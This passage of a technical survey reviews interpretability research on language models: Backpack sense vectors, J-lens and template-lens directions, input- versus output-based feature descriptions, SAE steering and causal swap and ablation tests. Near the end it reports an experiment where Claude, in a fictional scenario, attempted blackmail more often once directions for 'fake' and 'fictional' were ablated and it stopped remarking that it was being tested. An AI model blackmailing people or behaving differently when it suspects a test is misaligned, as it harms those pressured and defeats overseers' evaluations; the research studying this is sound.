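| Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of long-range context | 26.5 | 32.7 |
| Accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test | 76.3% | 81.9% |

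A transformer with 170 million parameters would have been a stronger baseline. The Backpack also took longer to train. In a smaller model, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per word, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64, so one direction per word is too few for this design.

The sum in a Backpack shows that "barks" contributed 1.8 logits to "dog", but it doesn't explain why "barks" received a weight of 0.6. That weight is computed by a transformer that is as hard to understand as any other.

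Most follow-up work has kept the Backpack architecture. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) gives sense vectors to Chinese characters, and the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists work that edits a model by changing selected sense vectors. These methods all require training a Backpack from scratch, but most strong models are ordinary transformers.

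Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried three ways of converting an already trained model, SmolLM2-360M, into a Backpack. Its perplexity rose from 25 to between 196 and 357. They attribute the rise to the model's final states varying in too many directions for a mixture of a few sense vectors to match. The 32 most important directions covered 84.9% of the variance, and reaching 99% took 697. They acknowledge that this isn't a strict limit, since the sense vectors change with the words in the text. The explanation also doesn't apply to a model trained as a Backpack from the start, which can learn final states that suit the sum.

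Their alternative, ACROS, leaves the original model frozen and computes

new final state = original final state + g × (sum of sense vectors),

where g is a learned number that starts at zero. Perplexity stays at 25.1. But the original state is still there as one dense vector, so ACROS adds a sum of word-linked vectors to the state without splitting the state into one. The added part also seems to have little influence on the output. When Cruz and Aji strengthened a well-chosen sense by 20%, the probability of suitable substitutes for a word rose by only about 0.1% of its value. ACROS's sense weights identified the right dictionary sense of a word about as well as always picking the first one listed (an F1 score of 65.0 against 65.2). That is still a decent result for a method that never saw sense labels, and the original model scored 56.2.

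Other designs split a representation into a sum of directions that are not tied to words. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) rebuilds the final state from a few learned prototype vectors with nonnegative weights. It also passes the remainder to the output, so every logit is exactly the sum of the prototypes' contributions and a remainder. The prototypes start as random vectors and have no assigned tokens, so they are more like sparse autoencoder features than word directions.

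Forcing a model to use word directions during training can also harm what it learns. Oskin, whose legible transformer has neurons designed to be easy to interpret, notes that tying an attention head's output to the vocabulary gives training a shortcut, in which the head learns how common each word is overall and stops responding to the context. The legible transformer therefore restricts what its units detect but not what they output.

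### Concepts longer than one token

A sum of token directions has no single term for a phrase such as "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that adding the directions for "black" and "hole" would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction, so a phrase needs its own direction.

The template lens, which derives a word's direction from passages where that word would come next, can supply one. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write such passages for about 12,700 common words. The direction for word w at a given layer is

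t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average state at the end of the passages for w, μ is the average over the other words, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Where the J-lens could show only "black" in a transcript about blackmail, the template lens showed "blackmail". On questions with an unstated intermediate concept, the J-lens got sharply worse as the concept's name grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about the same. It has its own weaknesses, though. Every new word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and some words appear near the top for texts they have nothing to do with. Even at the final layer, the word the model wrote next was among the top ten only 67% of the time.

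Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, generates candidate phrases instead of relying on a fixed list. It takes promising first tokens from the J-lens or a similar lens and has the model complete them into phrases, with the original text as context. To get a direction for a phrase, it prompts the model to remember the phrase and follows this with an unrelated sentence about Paris. It subtracts the typical hidden state at each position in that sentence, then averages the results. Finally, it converts this direction to the layer of interest, scores it against the hidden state being interpreted, and ranks the phrase together with ordinary tokens.

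The developers checked these directions on 500 words that are single tokens and so already have a J-lens direction. They split each word into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and derived a direction from the pieces. Out of the 500 original directions, the closest to the derived one was the word's own in 98.0–99.8% of cases. Using only the first piece or the average of the two gave the correct match at most 66.8% of the time.

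On 2,400 prompts with an unstated multi-token concept, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, averaged over five models. The template lens did so 21.7% of the time. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When the researchers added it by hand, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases. The model can often produce the phrase from the text and a first token alone, so the evidence about the hidden state comes from the separate scoring step rather than from the candidates.

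The *oracle lens*, also by Gurnee and colleagues, approximates a hidden state as a sum of phrase directions, whereas the template lens and Concept Lens rank phrases by projection. It uses two fine-tuned models. The first is trained to turn any phrase into a template-lens direction and then frozen. The second, the oracle, takes a hidden state and outputs a set of phrases, and reinforcement learning rewards it when a nonnegative sum of their directions is close to the state. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the sums explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that makes all directions of variation count equally, so the figure isn't comparable with the 10% for the J-space.

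With ten phrases of four tokens each, the oracle produced "personal leverage over him" in the blackmail transcript and "delete keys while iterating" just before the return statement of a buggy function. But at most positions the phrases were just likely continuations of the text. Comments on the situation appeared mainly at punctuation, line breaks and the ends of messages.

A natural language autoencoder also describes a state in words and rebuilds it, but its two halves train together, so the reconstructor can learn to use false statements. Gurnee and colleagues expect fewer false statements from the oracle lens because it has to rebuild the state as a weighted sum of phrase directions fixed in advance. The oracle lens also shows each phrase's weight, which free text doesn't. But training still rewards any phrase whose direction reduces the error, whether or not it fits the text. Pursuit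 used "retail" to rebuild the Chinese word for "reader" for the same reason.

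## Do input-based and output-based descriptions of a feature agree?

Researchers can name a feature after the texts that activate it or after the words it makes more likely. The two descriptions often differ. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared them for 100 features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them similar in 41% of cases. Both descriptions can be correct when they differ, because a feature can detect a pattern without promoting a word, or the reverse.

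### Detecting a pattern and promoting a word

Suppose a neuron in the toy model has the input vector (0, 1), which determines what activates it, and the output vector (1, 0), which it adds to the state. If the state is (0, 1), which points along "car", the neuron's activation is 1 and the state becomes (1, 1). The logit of "dog" rises from 0 to 1 and that of "cat" from 0.6 to 1.4, while "car" stays at 1. Someone who studied the neuron's inputs would correctly call it a "car" neuron, and someone who studied its effect would correctly say it promotes "dog" and "cat". The two descriptions can also differ for an SAE feature, because its encoder and decoder are separate.

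Sometimes neither description makes much sense without the other. One feature in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but it promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". If an engineer read only the input-based description and strengthened the feature to get more business writing, the model would write more about war.

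### Both descriptions on trial

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways to describe a feature. In each, a language model, GPT-4o mini, turned the evidence into a short description:

- *Activating examples* are the passages on which the feature is most active. Most of these descriptions came from public databases.
- *Vocabulary projection* applies the logit lens to the feature's direction, and takes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
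- *Token change* runs the model on 32 random snippets of text, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high activation, and takes the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking by average change in logit.

Vocabulary projection needs only one matrix multiplication, but token change also captures what later layers do with the feature.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the target model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model read the description and had to pick the set of texts that came from the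 right feature, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

The study covered about 12,000 features, including SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and individual neurons from the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B. In all of these models, activating examples did better on the input test, while the two output-based methods did better on the output test. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a similar result from earlier work by Paulo and colleagues (2024), who found that several input-based scores for descriptions were negatively correlated with a score based on interventions.

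Descriptions that combined input-based and output-based evidence usually did best on both tests. For Gemma-2, they beat the best single method by 6–10%. The exception was on the Llama neurons, where an input-based method came first on the input test. This is unsurprising, because that method generates several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations, which is close to what the test measures.

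Part of the gain from combining descriptions may come from length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence-writing model more chances to include a word that activates the feature. But length alone would not explain why the output-based methods do better on the output test when used separately.

The output-based methods were weaker for some kinds of features. Projection did worse in early layers, as the logit lens does. Descriptions of SAE features from the residual stream reached about 66% on the output test, compared with 45–50% for features and neurons from MLP layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that individual MLPs change the residual stream gradually, which makes their features harder to steer with. They also describe the output test as fairly noisy, and note that a word list poorly describes a feature that represents something like position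 in the text.

To find out how the descriptions differed, the researchers read the pairs for 100 Gemma features themselves:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output-based description is a broader version of the input-based one | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

This sample contains only descriptions that passed both tests, so it is not typical of all features. A description based on activating examples also had to be informative about the feature's effect, and one based on projection also had to be informative about its inputs. The rate of agreement among all features is probably lower.

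Output-based descriptions can also help when there are no activating examples. In some of the Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of the features seemed to be dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based descriptions and word lists of 1,850 such features to write about 1,600 prompts for each. Of these features, 62% of those from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLPs activated on at least one prompt.

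These features were evidently not dead, but the result is weaker evidence that the word lists identified what the features detect. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt of just the start-of-text marker and one listed token was enough. That is an unusual input for a language model, and with so many attempts per feature, some prompts could have worked by chance.

### Choosing features for steering

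Steering means changing a model's hidden states to push its output towards a concept. For an SAE feature, this usually means increasing its activation. Researchers have often chosen which feature to steer by looking at its activating examples, assuming that a feature that activates on text about hair will also make the model write about hair.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this assumption with two scores. Both start from L, the 20 tokens that score highest when the logit lens is applied to the feature's direction. If T is the set of tokens that activate the feature most strongly in a collection of sentences, then

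input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T).

The output score measures whether strengthening the feature really promotes the tokens in L. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and find the token from L that the model ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p.

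The output score is P with the feature strongly amplified minus P without amplification. Because V is very large, the first factor in P is close to 1 for any token ranked near the top, so the score is roughly the increase in one token's probability.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. Features rarely scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

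Two of their examples show what this means in practice:

| | Feature in layer 8 | Feature in layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text after strong amplification | "school school school" | "hair hair hair" |

With a more moderate push, the "hair" feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

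The "primary" feature is the more surprising of the two because amplifying it makes the model write "school", even though its activating tokens and projected tokens agree. The feature seems to represent that the current word is "primary", and later layers use this to predict the next word. Agreement between activating examples and a vocabulary projection is therefore not enough to establish what a feature does to the output, especially in early layers.

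The two descriptions can be related even when the input score is low, because the score only counts exact matches between the word that activates the feature and the words on its list. A feature that was active on "trade" and promoted "war" would score zero, although the two words are clearly connected. The scores show only that features seldom strongly promote the word they have just detected, not that inputs and outputs generally conflict.

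Selecting features by output score made steering more successful. Arad and colleagues steered the model with each feature to generate 50 short texts, then counted how often the feature's top tokens appeared. The average was 0.5–0.6 per text for all features, but 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Most features with high output scores are in later layers, but layer explains only part of the improvement, because selecting by output score among later layers alone still raised the average from about 0.8 to 1.1–1.4.

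There is some circularity here, since the output score and the measure of success both depend on the feature's top tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. Its developers had found SAEs poor at steering. Arad and colleagues repeated the evaluation on the chat version of Gemma-2 9B:

| Method | Score in layer 20 | Score in layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as first reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
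| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement is correct relative to AxBench's figures, but some of that improvement came from rerunning the test, before any features were selected. Selecting features by output score raised the result by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. Asking the model to write about the concept still worked about twice as well.

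Other selection methods have the same weakness as activating examples. Researchers sometimes pick the features whose activations correlate best with the behaviour they want. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the most correlated features were not the best set to steer with.

### A neuron for "John"

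A neuron that is active on several unrelated kinds of text can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If that vector has a clear meaning, the neuron may have a simple effect despite its varied inputs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) followed up this idea at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reading the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens instead of the plain unembedding matrix.

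One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing automated description, written from the neuron's activating examples, did not mention the name.

This neuron has a real effect only when its activation is negative, which is possible in Llama's gated MLPs. A negative activation reverses the neuron's output vector, so "John" is at the bottom of the vector's word list instead of the top.

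Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a rate per case, so a neuron could still have two unrelated meanings across different cases. For example, it could add "John" when its activation is negative and something about cooking when it is positive, but it would never contribute both at once.

The Jacobian lens could also miss a second concept that has no one-token name or whose effect varies with the context. The low rate is therefore good evidence that neurons seldom mix two concepts the lens can detect, but weaker evidence that each neuron has only one function.

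Besides using word lists, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap's second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), combines the two kinds of description by choosing neurons for both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons could evidently do both jobs, but Shone and Dunlap selected them for that, so the results don't show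 how common such neurons are.

### Goodfire's neuron studies

In October 2026, Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar conclusion about neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Each neuron has two *poles*, one for positive activations and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

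Cammarata's essay describes a case much like the John neuron. One neuron responds to the Titanic but also seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of those other cases, the next word was "boat". The tool that judged the contexts missed this because it used only the text before each activation. A description based on activating examples can therefore be wrong if it ignores the text that follows each activation, even when the examples contain the explanation for the neuron's effect.

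Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), traces which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. It then groups the neuron's activations into *modes* according to these connections, so a mode is defined partly by the neuron's effect. Activations on texts about different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron's connections are similar in both. Most neurons in the model studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

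They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to any particular neuron. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the network repaired some of the damage from switching the neuron off, reaching 73% of the most that such a repair could achieve. This tests the description against both the neuron's input and its output, because an error in predicting when the neuron is active counts only to the extent that it affects the model's output.

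The Goodfire and Anthropic figures support each other, but Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, while Shone and Dunlap's 1% is a share of sampled cases. A neuron pole with two related jobs would fall outside Cammarata's main category but would not add to Shone and Dunlap's count of unrelated concepts. Cammarata also says the 90% depends on how far into the weaker activations one looks and on what one counts as a single job.

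Weak activations may matter less than one would expect from their number. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature set as SAE features.

But a small share of a large network is still a lot of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's calculation had also left out one block of neurons that is always active. When inneratom-ai included that block, the share of active neurons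 kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to 18%. Clear descriptions of single neurons would help explain one token's prediction, but a reader could have to combine hundreds of thousands of them.

### Do readers invent the themes?

An output-based description may look convincing even if the direction has no particular meaning, because people and language models readily find themes in lists of words. Geva and colleagues provide the most direct control by comparing GPT-2's neurons with random vectors. Themes covered less than half as many of the top words for the random vectors as for the neurons. Chance themes are therefore common, but they cannot fully account for the neurons' results.

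Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test controls in a different way for themes that a reader has imagined, because such a theme would not help a judge recognize the texts that the feature produces. Arad and colleagues' output score involves no reader, because it depends only on the probability of a listed token.

Neither control can show that the model itself uses a direction. Suppose the top tokens of a random direction included several names of drinks. Steering strongly along it would probably make the model write about drinks, so the description "drinks" would pass the output test. This is a bigger concern for SAE features, which come from a separate training process, than for neurons, whose output vectors are part of the model.

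The objection applies less to the John neuron than to a typical word list, because nobody has to find a theme in a single name. But the neuron is still one example from a model with more than 450,000 MLP neurons, and Shone and Dunlap could choose which one to show.

Theme-finding is harder to rule out when people judge whether two things are related. If a reader can find a link between almost any two concepts, few pairs will count as unrelated, and neurons will look cleaner than they are. The same tendency could inflate the 23% of feature pairs whose descriptions Gur-Arieh and colleagues thought made sense together. One pair's input-based description was about political events and its output-based one about days, weeks and months. Politics and scheduling are plausibly linked, but so are many descriptions paired at random. Asking people to judge random pairs as well, without telling them which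 are which, would show how much of the 23% is due to chance.

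## Does changing a word direction change what the model does?

A direction can have a clear label and still have no effect on the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change how much of the direction a hidden state contains, run the remaining layers, and compare the new output with the old one. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations in Pythia models became readable before they had a causal effect on the output. Where adding a vector to the hidden state had no effect, increasing the vector's strength did not produce one.

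### Steering, ablation and swaps

*Steering* adds a multiple of a word direction v to the state, giving h + αv. *Ablation* removes whatever the state contains along v, giving h − (h · v)v if v has length 1. A *swap* exchanges the amounts of two words. Gurnee and colleagues compute it as

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h.

The columns of V are the directions of the two words. V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V, and c contains the weights that bring a weighted sum of these directions closest to h. The function σ swaps the two weights. The part of h perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

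Suppose the toy state has a third coordinate that the unembedding matrix ignores, making the state (2, 1, 3), and the rows of that matrix serve as the word directions. The weights of "dog" and "cat" are 0.67 and 1.67. Swapping these weights adds the "dog" direction to the state once and subtracts the "cat" direction once.

| Edit | New state | dog | cat | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
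| Steer by 2 × dog | (4, 1, 3) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Ablate "dog" | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Swap "dog" and "cat" | (2.2, 0.4, 3) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The directions for "dog" and "cat" overlap, so steering towards "dog" also raises "cat" by 1.6, and ablating "dog" lowers "cat" by the same amount. An edit meant for one word can therefore affect what the model does by changing another word.

If removing a direction changes the answer, the model was probably using something along that direction. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the direction, or it may have restored what was removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports a clear case of restoration in Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times in a row. Removing one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 correct answers intact. Removing ten directions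 during that pass left only 6 of them correct, so the later passes could apparently rebuild one missing concept but not ten.

Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but a strong intervention may create a state that the model would never produce by itself. Swapping one word direction for another is more informative because it should produce a particular new answer. If a model is counting a spider's legs, replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction should change the answer from eight to six. An intervention that merely disrupts the computation is unlikely to produce that answer.

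Any large edit can disturb a model, so researchers compare it with edits of the same size that use a random direction or an unrelated word. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) made this comparison on prompts that assume something false. Removing the J-lens direction of the false word led the language model Minerva-7B to correct the falsehood in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, or the direction of an unrelated word or the true word, never led to a correction. Removing the false word's direction also made the answer worse in 3 of 25 cases, and the paper concludes that the J-lens is more useful for reading states than for changing them.

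*Clamping* tests whether an edit works indirectly, through other coordinates. Researchers make the edit while holding those coordinates at their values from the unedited run. If the effect disappears, the edit was working through them.

### Changing what the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens directions of "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, swapping in only words that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers. After the swap, the swapped-in word was among the top five answers in 88% of trials.

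This shows that J-lens directions can change a report, but other directions for the same concept might do so equally well. To compare them, the researchers used concept vectors, each calculated as the state for one concept minus the average state for others. They split each vector into a J-space part, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then scaled all the changes to the same size and swapped each part separately.

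| What they swapped | Target in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the two words | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% success rate seems to depend on the J-space. Later layers could detect the concept in the remainder and write it back along the J-lens directions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the relevant J-lens coordinates clamped at every layer and position, and the success rate fell to zero.

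To scale the two parts equally, the researchers had to enlarge the one with 6–7% of the variance roughly fourfold relative to the other, because it has only about a quarter of the vector's length. The test therefore shows that a change of a given size affects the report far more inside the J-space than outside it, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural size.

A second experiment tested whether Claude could report a state from earlier in the text. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked what it detected. In most trials, Claude named the word. It did not write "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the direction wasn't just making Claude write the word as soon as it could. The J-space parts of concept vectors worked almost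 as well as pure J-lens directions, while the rest of those vectors seldom worked, even at several times the strength.

### How much of this follows from the definition?

The J-lens defines the direction for "rugby" by its average effect on the output, so it is unsurprising that adding this direction makes the model output "rugby". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the definition alone should produce some relationship between the lens and verbal reports.

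The weak effect of the remainder also follows largely from how it is computed. Pursuit, the procedure that finds the J-space part, subtracts J-lens directions until the remainder is nearly perpendicular to the directions it chose. A word's J-lens score is an inner product with that word's direction, so adding the remainder should barely change the scores of the chosen words on average. The contrast between 59% and 5% is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

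The report experiments mostly confirm that the J-lens measures what its developers designed it to measure. Their result wasn't guaranteed, because the definition concerns the average effect of tiny changes, while a swap is a large change in one particular prompt. The lens could have failed to predict when "lightning" would appear. But evidence that the model *reasons* with these directions has to come from cases where the predicted output is not the word swapped in.

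### Swapping an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" without writing it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, Claude's answer changed from "8" to "6". The definition of the J-lens implies that this edit should make "ant" more likely, but it doesn't imply that the answer should change to "6".

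The test covered 50 such two-step questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category. The new answer became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Similar swaps worked on other kinds of tasks. In a couplet whose first line ended in "night", replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also affected the word before the rhyme. When Claude was asked for the opposite of "small" in Chinese, swapping the English words "big" and "long" changed its Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

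One form of the circularity objection remains, because the direction for "ant" might contain a little of the direction for "6". In the toy model, adding "dog" raises "cat" for this reason. To check, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer in different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate concept worked because its direction contained some of the answer's, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses "ant" to compute "6".

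They also built directions for the intermediate concepts without using the J-lens. For "China", for example, they averaged the states from prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part of each direction, a sum of 25 J-lens directions, typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance. On 90 questions, swapping that part changed the answer to match the new concept 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the J-lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder changed the answer 28% of the time, or 6% when they clamped the concept's J-space coordinates.

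The 28% is a substantial effect for a part of the state that supposedly plays little role in the reasoning. Clamping the original coordinates stops the new concept from entering the J-space, but it also keeps the old one there. The 6% therefore shows that the J-space usually determines the result when the two parts of the state represent different concepts, but not that the rest of the state has no effect on later layers.

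The template lens derives a word's direction from average states just before the word appears, without measuring causal effects. For single-token concepts, its directions worked about as well in swaps as J-lens directions did. They also worked for longer names. For example, replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swaps can therefore succeed even when the directions weren't chosen for their causal effects, although both lenses identify states from which the model is likely to say a word.

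The result hardest to explain as circular is in an appendix. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating the "France" direction in late layers made Claude less likely to say "France", as the definition predicts. Ablating it in the early middle layers had almost no effect when the task was to name the country, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when the task was to name a different one. Weakening another concept of the same kind by the same amount had a much smaller effect. The definition doesn't predict that ablation would make "France" more likely, since the direction promotes the word on average. Presumably, the model needed the direction to identify which country to avoid.

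### One edit, many questions

If a direction represents a concept in a general form, the same swap should work for any question about that concept. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the state had little of the original word's direction before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the J-lens doesn't find.

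Swapping a word direction did not affect some tasks, even though the word was present in the model's representations. The researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one at the positions of the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage. The pattern held across eight passages, so the model seems to need the word direction to answer questions about the language but not to write in it.

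In a similar experiment on line lengths, swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed Claude's answer about a line's length from 46 to 65, but didn't change where it broke lines when continuing the text. The second result adds little evidence, because number words were absent from the readings during the continuation task, and swapping coordinates close to zero has little effect.

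Successful swaps also don't show how the model combines concepts. The same words could be active for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) describes a causal test of whether the J-space links concepts to roles, such as which animal did the chasing. The test includes positive controls to distinguish an absence of structure from a method too weak to detect it.

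### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, using light, medium and heavy ablations that covered different ranges of layers. They spared the directions for the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation wouldn't directly stop Claude from saying its answer. Ablation left most next-word predictions on ordinary text unchanged, but heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

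They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks:

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), picking the odd one out, finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammar (CoLA) |
| Score well below that of the smaller, unedited Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, trivia (TriviaQA), translation, summarization, writing sonnets |
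| Smaller loss with written-out reasoning than with a direct answer | Math word problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

The researchers conclude that the model can classify text and extract information from it without the J-space, but needs it to infer something and build on the inference. They think written-out reasoning protects math performance because the intermediate results are in the text, so the model doesn't have to hold them internally.

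Answer format may explain part of the pattern. In the tasks where performance held up, the model mostly chooses among options or copies from a passage, while in those where it dropped, the model has to produce its own words. For example, MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but performance held up only on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. Sparing the likely next tokens doesn't protect words the model will need a few tokens later, such as the second half of a name or a rhyme in a sonnet. The math results count against answer format being the full explanation, since written-out solutions require far more words than direct answers, yet performance on them dropped less.

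### The outside review and tests on Qwen

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. The reviewer expects the lens's errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because an edit also adds or removes the erroneous part of the direction.

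The review's main alternative explanation for the two-step swaps is that the model answers in a single step. The reviewer rejects this for Claude because swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer. Under this explanation, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might separately identify a general French component and the need for a capital, then add the two directions to get "Paris". Swapping "France" would then work because "France" and "Paris" share the French component. The reviewer finds the rhyming example even harder to explain this way.

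The reviewer is less convinced by ablation experiments in which the model then writes a long text. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive, and ablated directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The ablation may just have stopped Claude from writing such words, which would change everything it wrote next, a problem that doesn't arise when a swap changes a one-word answer.

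With two junior colleagues, the reviewer also repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens averaged over 25 passages. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Concepts in foreign-language prompts | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Two-step questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
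| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The reviewer attributes the two-step result to questions that were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are related. The reviewer also suggests that the failures could come from experimental mistakes or a weaker model. This may be right, but the comparison with answer swaps was the main reason to believe that Claude computes the intermediate step, and on Qwen the same comparison supported the alternative explanation.

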